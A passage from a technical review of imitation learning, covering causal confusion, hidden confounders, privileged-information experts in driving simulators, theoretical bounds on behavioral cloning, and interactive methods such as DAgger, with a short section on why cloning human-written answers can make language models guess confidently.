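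Spencer and colleagues could not demonstrate an improvement on the usual benchmarks because plain cloning already performed well on them. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,258 in Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 in HalfCheetah against 4,487. These results are for the standard tasks, so they don't show how cloning performs with a misleading input. However, Spencer and colleagues also report that plain cloning produced reasonable results when they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimization and different models.

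Some of de Haan and colleagues' results support the objection. DAgger and GAIL, which both train on states that the learner reaches, eventually overcame the added previous action without any search for causes. GAIL practices in the environment until its behavior resembles the demonstrations, and its learning curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly. However, deleting the misleading input also solved the problem, using only the original demonstrations. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and de Haan and colleagues describe the confusion as an effect of the shift in states.

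A sharper test is whether the expert's action for a given observation would depend on how that observation came about. Under pure covariate shift, it would not. The brake-light example fits pure covariate shift, because an image of a pedestrian with the brake light off calls for braking whoever was driving. The six robot tasks may not fit, because the clones saw only joint positions, and the same positions can require different actions at different speeds. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden influence of this kind can ruin a clone even with unlimited data. Researchers have studied this problem separately, for experts who know more than the learner.

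The inertia problem is harder to classify. It got worse with more data, which is evidence against a simple shortage of examples, but the extra hours contained mostly the same behavior. An experiment could increase the share of moments when a stationary car starts to move, without changing the size of the dataset. If the cars then restarted, it would suggest that the original recordings contained the necessary examples, but in too small a proportion.

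### Asking people what matters

Reweighting can't help if the cause and the cue always vary together in the recordings. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that stands next to a bowl in every demonstration. If the bowl is always 10 centimeters to the left, "go to the cup" and "go 10 centimeters to the right of the bowl" produce the same movements, and so does any average of the two. For a linear policy that multiplies the inputs X by weights W, the weights W + V fit the data as well as W whenever XV = 0, and more demonstrations of the same arrangement would not change this. If someone then moves the bowl 30 centimeters, a policy that relies equally on both objects misses the cup by 15 centimeters.

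In their method, the teacher attaches small printed markers to the relevant objects before demonstrating the task, so that the robot's camera can track them, and mentions relevant objects aloud during the task. Software blacks out the rest of each image, and the robot learns from what is left. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the complete images, so the robot no longer needs markers or instructions.

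Dai and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red block. In the demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right side of the table. After 120 demonstrations, their method almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller on the familiar sides, where their method succeeded over 80% of the time and the others over 50%. Part of the improvement in the middle may come from extra images of random arrangements, labeled with the relevant objects and their positions, which most of the other methods did not receive. Because the experimenters moved the block themselves, the test measures how the robot handles a new situation rather than whether it drifts into one through its own errors.

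Eye movements can supply similar information with less effort from the teacher. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) records where people look while they play Atari games or drive in CARLA. It adds a penalty to the usual imitation loss for differences between the parts of the image that activate the network most strongly and the parts where the person was looking. The gaze target for each frame also includes places the person looked at shortly before and after it, with less weight. The network doesn't need gaze data after training.

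On 15 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, this raised scores by an average of 27% over plain cloning. Combining it with an earlier method that uses gaze to decide which parts of the network to switch off during training raised the gain to 33%. However, the clone often still scored well below one that had never seen the previous action. In Q*bert, plain cloning scored 8,646 on the normal screen and 3,597 with the previous action visible, and gaze raised the second score to 5,840. In CARLA, the driving score improved by about 8% on both familiar and new routes, based on one trained network per method.

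Gaze helps most when the misleading cue is somewhere people don't look, such as a symbol in the corner of the screen. It helps less when the cue is the change from one frame to the next, because a person watching the right object also looks at the pixels that reveal the previous action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accordingly say they did not design GABRIL for the copycat problem.

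## Experts who know more than the learner (from 2020)

The clone that relied on the brake light had more information than it needed, but a clone can also have too little. For example, a driver may slow down because of a siren, and a clone trained on camera images cannot connect the slowing to its cause. The siren is a *hidden confounder*, a factor that the learner cannot observe and that influences both the expert's actions and their results. Such a clone can perform badly even if it predicts the expert's actions as accurately as its inputs allow, and more recordings of the same kind don't help.

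### Two doors

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The expert knows which door hides the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not where the prize was before the door was opened.

A model trained on these recordings correctly predicts that the expert will open each door half the time. To imitate the expert, it therefore picks a door at random, say door 1. Let θ be the door with the prize and a the door picked. If the expert had made the pick, it would settle the matter:

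P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1.

The imitator picked without knowing θ, so its own pick is an intervention and reveals nothing:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2.

The recordings contain only the expert's picks, so the model has learned the first formula. It predicts with certainty that the prize is behind whichever door it picks.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a version of this example with two boxes, one of which contains a frog. They call the mistake a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

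The damage grows if the game continues. Suppose the prize door stays the same for many rounds, but the expert now opens the right door only 90% of the time. The right door gives a reward in three rounds out of four, and the wrong one in one out of four. Each time the imitator opens door 1 and gets no reward, that result divides the odds of door 1 against door 2 by three. But an expert would be nine times as likely to open door 1 if the prize were there, so a model that treats the imitator's choice as the expert's also multiplies the odds by nine. Each failure therefore triples the odds in the model that door 1 is right.

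| Failures at door 1 | Probability of door 1, pick treated as the expert's | Probability of door 1, pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

The middle column is correct as a prediction about the expert. An expert who knows where the prize is and opens door 1 three times in a row, despite getting nothing, has probably picked the right door. The model goes wrong only when it applies this reasoning to its own picks.

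Ortega and colleagues ran a similar test with five slot-machine arms, one of which paid out most often. They calculated an imitator's picks over 20 rounds, three times with each formula. When the imitator treated its picks as the expert's, it mostly repeated one arm, the wrong one in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms at first and came to favor the best one in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

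### Counterfactual teaching

Their remedy, *counterfactual teaching*, needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available during training. The learner first assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then samples its own action from these probabilities and takes it. The expert then reveals what it would have done. The learner's penalty is the *log loss*, −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the expert's action.

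The learner's history now contains its own picks, which depend on θ only through what it has already observed. Training therefore teaches it to ignore the picks as evidence and learn only from their results. After enough training, it behaves as if it sampled a door from its current probabilities and then did what the expert would do if the prize were behind that door.

The procedure resembles DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues give a different reason for it. DAgger adds little if the learner can already predict the expert perfectly, but the self-delusion remains no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has.

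They leave the case where no expert is available as an open problem. If the learner picks door 2 but the expert in the recording picked door 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after picking door 2. Another recording that begins with door 2 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day.

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, which take their own earlier words as input. They imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly claims the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction, then makes the same claim when asked again. They argue that a model should treat the customer's words as observations and its own as interventions. The distinction matters little when the observations already reveal the hidden information.

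### What interaction adds

A learner that gets several attempts can sometimes work out what the expert knew. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study hidden facts that stay fixed for a whole run, like the location of the prize. They repeated the five-arm problem over 2,000 steps, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. The imitator that treated its picks as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The other imitator matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first random pick for the rest of the run and was right only one time in five. A slight change in either error rate could switch it from success to failure.

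A less reliable expert made cloning work in more settings. The door example shows why. A pick by an expert who is right only 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of nine. One empty door then outweighs that pick, and the probability of door 1 falls to a third.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a general bound for a learner trained on its own states. Its average loss per step over a very long run is at most the recoverability constant, μ, times its eventual error in matching the expert. This loss can shrink to zero if the learner can eventually identify the hidden fact and the expert could repair the learner's early mistakes. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from the whole run, including the early ones, and for some problems no better bound is possible. The learner can train on its own states by having an expert label them or by practicing in the environment.

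In one of Swamy and colleagues' robot tests, a simulated runner had to reach a target speed that only the expert knew. The learner could observe whether it was above or below the target. Giving the learner its last five steps of history made plain cloning worse but did not sharply reduce DAgger's performance. Each result averages only four training runs. Swamy and colleagues conclude that offline remedies for copycat policies cannot have strong guarantees, although Wen and colleagues' adversary helped in simulation.

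### When recordings are enough

Some tasks allow no second attempt, so the learner may have only recordings of the expert to learn from. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first published in 2020) works out when such a learner can match the expert despite seeing less.

Their main example uses drone videos of highway traffic, which show each car's speed and position but not the tail lights that drivers also use. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light of the car ahead, and the driver always chooses it and scores 1. The light is on half the time whatever the traffic is doing, so the driver's actions look random to a learner that sees only the traffic. A perfect clone therefore picks each action half the time and scores 0.5 on average.

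In their test, Zhang and colleagues start with a graph in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. They remove the arrows that leave the action, then look for a set of inputs that the learner can see before it acts and that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, cloning the expert's action from those inputs matches the expert's performance. If none exists, no policy can guarantee a match in every situation that fits the graph.

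The highway graph fails because the tail light has one arrow to the driver's action and another to the outcome, and the learner can't see anything that blocks this connection. The graph would pass without the arrow from the light to the outcome. That arrow would be absent if drivers reacted to the light out of habit and the traffic alone determined which action was best. The clone still couldn't predict each reaction, but its errors wouldn't change the average outcome.

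The test can also reject inputs that look useful. In another experiment, the learner could see whether a car on the left was braking. This braking depended on the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. The expert's action didn't depend on the weather, but a clone that used the left car's braking would indirectly respond to the weather. A clone that used only the speed of the car ahead reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002. Adding the left car's braking increased the distance to 0.29.

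Failing the test doesn't always rule out imitation. Sometimes the actual probabilities in the recordings determine a policy that achieves the expert's results without making the same choices in the same situations. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for such a policy.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the test to several decisions in a row. Their first example is a driver who reacts to car horns and a clone that has no microphone. If the cars around the driver fully determine the horns, a clone with cameras on every side doesn't need the sound. A clone without side cameras may score 0.5 where the driver scores 1.

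Their sequential test works backward from the last decision. A decision passes if it meets the earlier condition with the clone's own rules in place for all later decisions, or if those later rules stop it from affecting the outcome. For example, a clone might have to choose a lane before it can read a sign whose contents the expert already knew. If the clone can read the sign in time to change lanes, and then chooses by the sign alone, its first choice does not affect the outcome.

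Kumor and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random problems for each of several graphs. In a graph where a later decision could make up for an earlier one, cloning from all the visible inputs missed the expert's average result by 0.26%, while cloning from the inputs their test chose missed it by 0.04%. Both errors are small, so the examples in which a clone drops from 1 to 0.5 are extreme cases rather than typical ones. The test also requires someone to supply a correct graph, which is difficult for a busy street. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the problem in these terms and presents standard cloning as the method to use when the graphical condition holds.

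### Noise that the expert cannot see

In these examples, the expert can see the confounder that is hidden from the learner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes such privileged information from influences that the expert can't see either, which act as noise in the demonstrations. A learner should try to infer the privileged information from its history but should not copy the effects of the noise.

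Suppose a gust pushes a drone's controls to the left for two seconds while the pilot tries to fly straight. After one second, the drone is too far left and the recorded command still points left. A clone may learn to steer left when it is already too far left, although the pilot was trying to do the opposite. A gust that lasted only an instant would have ended before the drone moved, and the errors would have averaged out.

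In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) address this with *instrumental variables*, a technique from economics. An instrument is something that affects the learner's input but has no connection to the noise. In the drone example, the position before the gust could be the instrument, because it helps determine where the drone is now but did not cause the gust. The learner then fits the pilot's commands using only the part of the current position that the earlier position predicts. One of their two algorithms can use a simulator, and the other needs only recordings. Both compared favorably with plain cloning on simulated control tasks, and neither requires an expert to answer questions during training.

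### Experts in a simulator

Engineers often give the expert privileged information on purpose. In a driving simulator, the expert can be a program that reads the exact position and speed of every car, which makes it much easier to write one that drives well. A model then learns to imitate that program from camera images. Chen and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 under the name Learning by Cheating.

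By 2025, these expert programs drove far better than the models trained on them. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the gap to information that the experts have and the models lack. An expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, but the model can't see the pedestrian, so the braking appears to have no cause. An expert may also pass close to another car because it knows that car's exact speed. The model then learns to pass just as close, which is riskier because it can only estimate the speed.

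Nguyen and colleagues therefore made the expert's view more like the student's. Their revised program, LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It brakes for nearby hazards instead of relying on precise forecasts, leaves more room when turning across oncoming traffic, and slows down at night and in heavy rain.

The expert had a detailed route, but the student received only the next point along it and often steered straight for that point even when something was in the way. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues removed a small network that added the point late in the calculation, and later supplied three points instead of one.

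They tested each change in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometers, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 meters.

| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |
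| Late route network removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Best final student | 62 | 95.2 |
| LEAD expert | 73 | 96.8 |

The second row is the clearest evidence that an expert's extra knowledge can harm its student. The model and the amount of data stayed the same, and LEAD itself drove about as well as the original expert. But LEAD also drove more cautiously, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that caution from the effect of its restricted view. The final student also had more data and additional sensors, so its score doesn't measure the benefit of matching the expert to the student.

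Changing the route information also made the student leave its route more often, because its tendency to steer toward the next point had been bringing it back after mistakes. Even the final student made more errors than its scores suggest. It completed 86.8% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding errors and a lack of recoveries, but they did not test this explanation. They suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

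Another option is to give the student more information. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes TRACE, a robot system whose teacher has privileged information and whose student must work from partial views. The student receives its past observations and a simulated plan made from the initial scene before the robot moves.

### Answers from better-informed writers

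Training a language model on answers written by people is also behavioral cloning. John Schulman, who led the development of ChatGPT, argued in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, on April 19, 2023, that this can teach a model to make things up. Berkeley News presents the talk in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

In an example reported by The Decoder, the training data pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, *Solo*. This trains a model that already contains the information to report it, but trains a model that lacks it to give a confident title anyway. The writer's knowledge is a hidden confounder because it explains why the answer was both confident and correct.

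Suppose the writers know the answers to 95 out of 100 questions and the model knows 60. If the model answers as often as they do, it must guess at least 35 times. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a demonstrator who knows less than the model would instead make it underconfident. Nguyen and colleagues could restrict their expert to what the student saw, but a human writer usually can't tell what a model knows.

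Later experiments support part of the argument. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports tests that varied the share of training examples containing facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar training examples. This is close to what Schulman's argument predicts, and it suggests that developers can change how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer by changing those training answers.

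A model could also give a false answer because it overuses a new fact, even if it hasn't learned a general habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offers a broader explanation based on theoretical work with Adam Kalai and others. He argues that the initial training on large amounts of text encourages false statements, and that later training makes this worse when it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. Both explanations could be true, but they imply different remedies. If Vempala is right, matching the writers' answers to the model's knowledge would not be enough, because training would still favor guessing over admitting ignorance.

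## Whether quadratic growth is inevitable (from 2020)

The H²ε theorem limits how badly a policy with a known error rate can perform, but an engineer about to record demonstrations needs to know how many to record. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state problem, the learner loses H²ε because it sometimes makes the wrong choice in the starting state. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that a single demonstration would prevent this error, since it contains the right action for both states the expert visits. Behavioral cloning would therefore not produce such a policy, even though one can exist.

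They therefore studied how the learner's *shortfall*, the amount by which its expected total reward falls below the expert's, depends on the number of demonstrations, n.

### How many demonstrations a finite problem needs

Rajaraman and colleagues consider problems with a finite number of states, |S|, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and policies that can follow a different rule at each step. If the expert is deterministic, a clone can copy its action wherever the recordings contain the same state at the same step, so it can err only in states that the recordings lack at that step.

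Suppose the expert is in a particular state at step 5 in 1% of runs. The chance that 100 demonstrations all miss that state is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so on average it adds at most 0.37 percentage points to the clone's error rate at step 5. Rarer states are more likely to be missed but add less error when they are, and common states are seldom missed. With n demonstrations, a state of any frequency adds at most 0.37/n. Summing over all |S| states gives an error rate of at most order |S|/n, so by the H²ε theorem the shortfall is at most of order |S|H²/n.

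No method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues built a problem in which the expert's action always leads to a state drawn at random, and any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. One state is common, and each of the others is drawn with probability 1/(n + 1), so n demonstrations will probably miss many of them. In a state they missed, the learner can only guess, and if it guesses wrong it gets no reward for the rest of the run.

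Querying the expert during training doesn't help with this problem. A learner that deviates from the expert's action ends up in the dead end, where it learns nothing about the other states. Its best option is to follow the expert in all n runs, which gives it the same data as n demonstrations. DAgger therefore cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because a single mistake here can ruin the whole run, which makes the recoverability constant μ about H.

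Knowing the dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads from one state to another, helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action after leaving those familiar states, then computes a policy whose frequencies match these estimates as closely as possible. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/n. Making the task ten times longer multiplies this bound by about 32, instead of the 100 that quadratic growth would give.

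Even with known dynamics, no method can guarantee a bound below order |S|H/n, because a run might start in a state that no demonstration contains and stay there. MIMIC-MD is also hard to compute exactly for long tasks, but an approximate solution increases the bound only by the approximation error.

### Log loss and whole trajectories

A bound that depends on the number of states isn't useful when the states are camera images, because there are far too many possible images. Foster and colleagues' bounds instead depend on log|Π|, where the *policy class* Π is the set of all policies that training could return. This logarithm is roughly the amount of information needed to single out one policy. In their notation, R is the largest possible total reward in a run. If only success at the end counts, R = 1. If every step can earn up to 1 (which they call *dense* rewards), R = H.

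Their analysis covers cloning with log loss, which chooses the policy that minimizes

Σ log(1/π(a | s)),

where the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 pays 0.11 for that step, and one that gives it 0.01 pays 4.6. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the policy with the lowest total is the one under which the complete recorded trajectories were most probable. Although training seems to treat each step as a separate exercise, with log loss it also fits whole trajectories.

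To measure this fit, Foster and colleagues use the *squared Hellinger distance* between the trajectories that the learner and the expert produce:

D² = Σ (√p_learner(τ) − √p_expert(τ))²,

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories τ. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Suppose that the expert always produces the same trajectory, and the learner produces it with probability 1 − q. Then D² = 2 − 2√(1 − q), which is close to q when q is small. For a deterministic expert, the squared distance is therefore roughly the chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point during a run.

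If the policy class contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

A simple case shows why the horizon does not appear. A deterministic policy that departs from the expert in 10% of runs has only a 0.003% chance of matching 100 complete demonstrations, however long they are.

To turn this into a statement about reward, let q be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward. Otherwise the learner loses at most R, so its shortfall is at most Rq. The value of q is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore switch from the expert's states to the learner's at no cost. Foster and colleagues show that q is at most 4D², which gives

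J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where J now stands for expected total reward.

### Why the older theorem still holds

This proof, like the one from 2010, assumes that a single mistake can ruin the whole run, but it gives a better estimate of q, how often a first mistake happens. The older argument bounds the error rate per step, ε, by about log|Π|/n, then multiplies by H to bound q. Foster and colleagues note that each of these two bounds is tight on its own. But they can't both be tight in the same problem, because q itself is at most of order log|Π|/n. The error rate per step gets that high only if a run with any errors has them on most of its steps, while q reaches Hε only if each bad run contains a single error on the expert's states.

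A policy with error rate ε can still lose H²ε, as Ross and Bagnell proved. But under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, cloning is unlikely to return such a policy once there are enough demonstrations to rule it out.

If every policy in the class is deterministic and training finds one that matches all the recorded actions, counting errors gives a guarantee similar to that of log loss. Log loss also works for stochastic policies and tolerates imperfect training, as long as the excess loss is small when added up over a whole run, which is demanding for a run of several thousand steps.

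### One rule or many

Whether quadratic growth returns depends on how log|Π| grows with the horizon H. Most modern systems use *parameter sharing*, where one network chooses the action at every step. If a longer task doesn't need a more complex network, log|Π| stays the same and the shortfall with dense rewards is of order H log|Π|/n. If each step has a separate rule, as in the Forward algorithm and in Rajaraman and colleagues' problems, the learner has to identify H rules, so log|Π| is proportional to H and the bound is quadratic.

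For a numerical comparison, take a problem with 20 states and two actions. There are 2²⁰ possible rules for a single step. With 100,000 demonstrations, Foster and colleagues' bound limits the shortfall to the following amounts, with 95% probability:

| Reward | One rule, H = 100 | One rule, H = 1,000 | Separate rules, H = 100 | Separate rules, H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 per run | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
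| Up to 1 per step | 0.14 | 1.4 | 11 | 1,109 |

With dense rewards, making the task ten times longer multiplies the bound by 10 if there is one rule and by 100 if there are many. Both values in the last column exceed the total reward available, so they guarantee nothing.

The linear growth with one rule is unavoidable, even if μ is 1 and the learner can ask an expert questions. Suppose one run in n starts in an unusual state and stays there. The learner may not see that state in n practice runs, and might then choose wrongly at all H steps when it first encounters it. Its average shortfall is therefore of order H/n.

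### When the expert acts at random

For experts who choose at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most of order

√(σ² log|Π|/n) + R log n × log|Π|/n.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward it can expect. At each step, the expected reward after the action the expert chose can differ from the average expected reward over the actions it might have chosen. The expected sum of the squares of these differences is σ².

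For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and the bound is the earlier one with an extra factor of log n. It is also zero for Syed and Schapire's coin-tossing expert, for whom the older bounds were useless. The new bound is as small for that expert as for a deterministic one, provided that the policy class includes the coin-tossing policy.

When the choices do matter, σ² can be as large as R². With dense rewards, keeping the shortfall below a fixed level can then take a number of demonstrations proportional to H², even with parameter sharing, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many. Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods can't avoid this. The number of demonstrations grows only linearly with H if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved a faster rate, of order |S|H² log n/n, for random experts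 in finite problems, but it holds only on average over the possible sets of demonstrations.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural network experts at different horizons. Each clone started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so the policy class contained the expert's policy.

Walker2d is a simulation in which a two-legged figure has to walk, and BeamRider is an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon H from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total averaged 1 at every horizon. The fraction of the expert's reward that the clone loses stays constant if the loss in the original units grows linearly with H, and rises in proportion to H if it grows quadratically.

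As the horizon grew with the number of demonstrations fixed, the fraction lost hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

The text experiment used sequences of nested brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order. A small transformer learned to finish sequences that needed exactly H more symbols, and a second transformer cloned it from its outputs. The clone got a reward of 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. The clone did worse as H grew, given the same number of demonstrations.

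Foster and colleagues argue that this happens because longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy, so log|Π| grows even though one network handles every step. A rough measure of the expert's complexity, based on the size of its weights, rose with H. In a fourth task, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, both this measure and the clone's losses rose only slightly. These results fit their explanation, but the measure is indirect, and drift could also make a clone worse on longer sequences.

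They also compared errors on held-out recordings with reward during a single training run in Walker2d. Log loss tracked the reward closely. Squared error was less reliable, since some policies with about the same error earned quite different rewards. Log loss may therefore make open-loop testing more informative, at least when the clone can represent the expert.

### When no available policy matches the expert

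Outside such experiments, engineers rarely know whether their policy class contains the expert's policy. Bagnell's linear model could drive the *Super Tux Kart* course, but it may not have been able to reproduce a person's steering exactly. If it couldn't, the new guarantee doesn't apply, which may be why more demonstrations failed to help. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the clone that can't hear sirens, because it can't reproduce the policy of an expert who responds to them.

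If the best available policy still has an error rate of ε per step, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning by counting errors includes a term RHε, which more demonstrations do not reduce. With dense rewards this term is H²ε, so the bound is again quadratic in H.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine this *misspecification* for log loss in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They prove that, even with unlimited data, cloning can return a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is larger than the best available policy's by a factor of order H.

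For example, suppose only two policies are available. Policy A copies the expert perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000. In the other run, which starts in an unusual situation, A gives the expert's action a probability of only one half at every step. Policy B has a 6% chance of making a wrong choice at the start of any run and is perfect otherwise. Over 100 steps, A's log loss in the unusual run is 100 × log 2, or about 69, so it averages 0.069 per run. B's average is log(1/0.94), or 0.062. Training therefore picks B, although B departs from the expert 60 times as often. At 1,000 steps, A's average rises to 0.69, and training would pick even a policy that goes wrong in 49% of runs over A. If A gave zero probability to even one action the expert took, its log loss would be infinite.

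The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps the factor constant by comparing policies on whole trajectories with a bounded score. However, the calculation is impractical for large models. They also prove that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has a factor of at least order H in the worst case, and the proof extends to some interactive methods, including Forward. The proof uses an example with an extremely small mismatch between the expert and the best available policy, so the result may not apply to larger ones. For log loss, the growth also occurs at ordinary levels of mismatch.

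A faster algorithm probably won't remove the problem altogether. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a simple family of language models, no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of H.

Foster and colleagues' proof for deterministic experts also relies on exact agreement between actions. For continuous actions such as steering angles, q is practically 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Cloning worked well on Walker2d, which has continuous actions, but explaining when cloning works in such settings requires a different theory.

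### When interaction provably helps

Interaction helps most clearly when the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss of reward. If each step also has its own rule, a log-loss version of DAgger has a shortfall of order μ log|Π|/n, ignoring a factor of log H, compared with R log|Π|/n for cloning. With dense rewards, μ = 1 and H = 100, DAgger's shortfall is a hundred times smaller. However, few current systems learn a separate rule for each step.

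A small μ also helps DAgger when no available policy matches the expert. With dense rewards, the bound then remains H²ε for cloning and μHε for DAgger. However, DAgger's ε is measured on the states the learner visits, where the expert may be harder to imitate.

With a shared network that can represent the expert, the comparison between cloning and interactive methods depends on whether one counts trajectories or single labels. Foster and colleagues count complete trajectories, so an interactive method's labels are counted H at a time. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labels. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action at one randomly chosen state from that run, and updates the policy before the next run. After m labels, its shortfall is at most of order μH log|Π|/m. Cloning with the same number of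 labels has only m/H demonstrations, which gives a bound of order RH log|Π|/m.

If a requested label costs C times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is much smaller than R/μ. For the five-minute drive, with a reward of up to 1 per step and μ = 50, R/μ is 7,500/50 = 150. A requested label could then cost many times as much as a recorded one and still be worthwhile.

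This calculation leaves out the new run of the policy that STAGGER needs for every label, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a road. The expert must also give isolated actions, which people find hard when they aren't in control. Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with neural networks as experts. On several tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. Their theory assumes discrete actions, so it doesn't directly explain these results.

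Combining recorded demonstrations with questions to the expert can also help. Li and Zhang describe a path along a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal, with a safe slope beside it. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits. A clone may get stuck in the rest area because it has no examples from there, while an interactive learner that starts without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff. Their hybrid method learns the path from demonstrations and then needs only a few questions about the rest area. On the simulated robots, when each requested label counted as two recorded ones, a suitable mix of the two did better overall than either alone.

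Foster and colleagues give further examples, which they admit are somewhat contrived. In one, the expert's first action is random and very hard to imitate, but its second action easily makes up for a bad first one. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the first action, whereas DAgger can choose badly and learn the correction. In another, the expert follows one of two policies that can be told apart in a state it never visits. A learner that deliberately goes to that state can identify the policy in a few runs, but DAgger does not explore in this way. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) continues this line of research for *value-based* imitation, which uses estimates of future reward.

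*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for on-policy distillation when the expert's feedback is noisy. The guarantee for its algorithm, NAIL, includes a term of order H log|Π|/n because each update uses the log loss of a complete trajectory. A different procedure removes the dependence on H under an extra condition, but its guarantee scales with |Π| instead of log|Π|. In the example with 20 states and one shared rule, that would replace a factor of 14 with one of about a million.

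## Continuous actions in robots (from 2022)

The guarantees for log loss don't cover continuous actions, because a cloned steering angle or joint position almost never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* for an expert whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number does. A learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n from n noise-free examples, but in the worst case its action still differs from the expert's on practically every new input. Dividing the range of actions into small bins would make exact matches possible, but the rounding introduces small errors.

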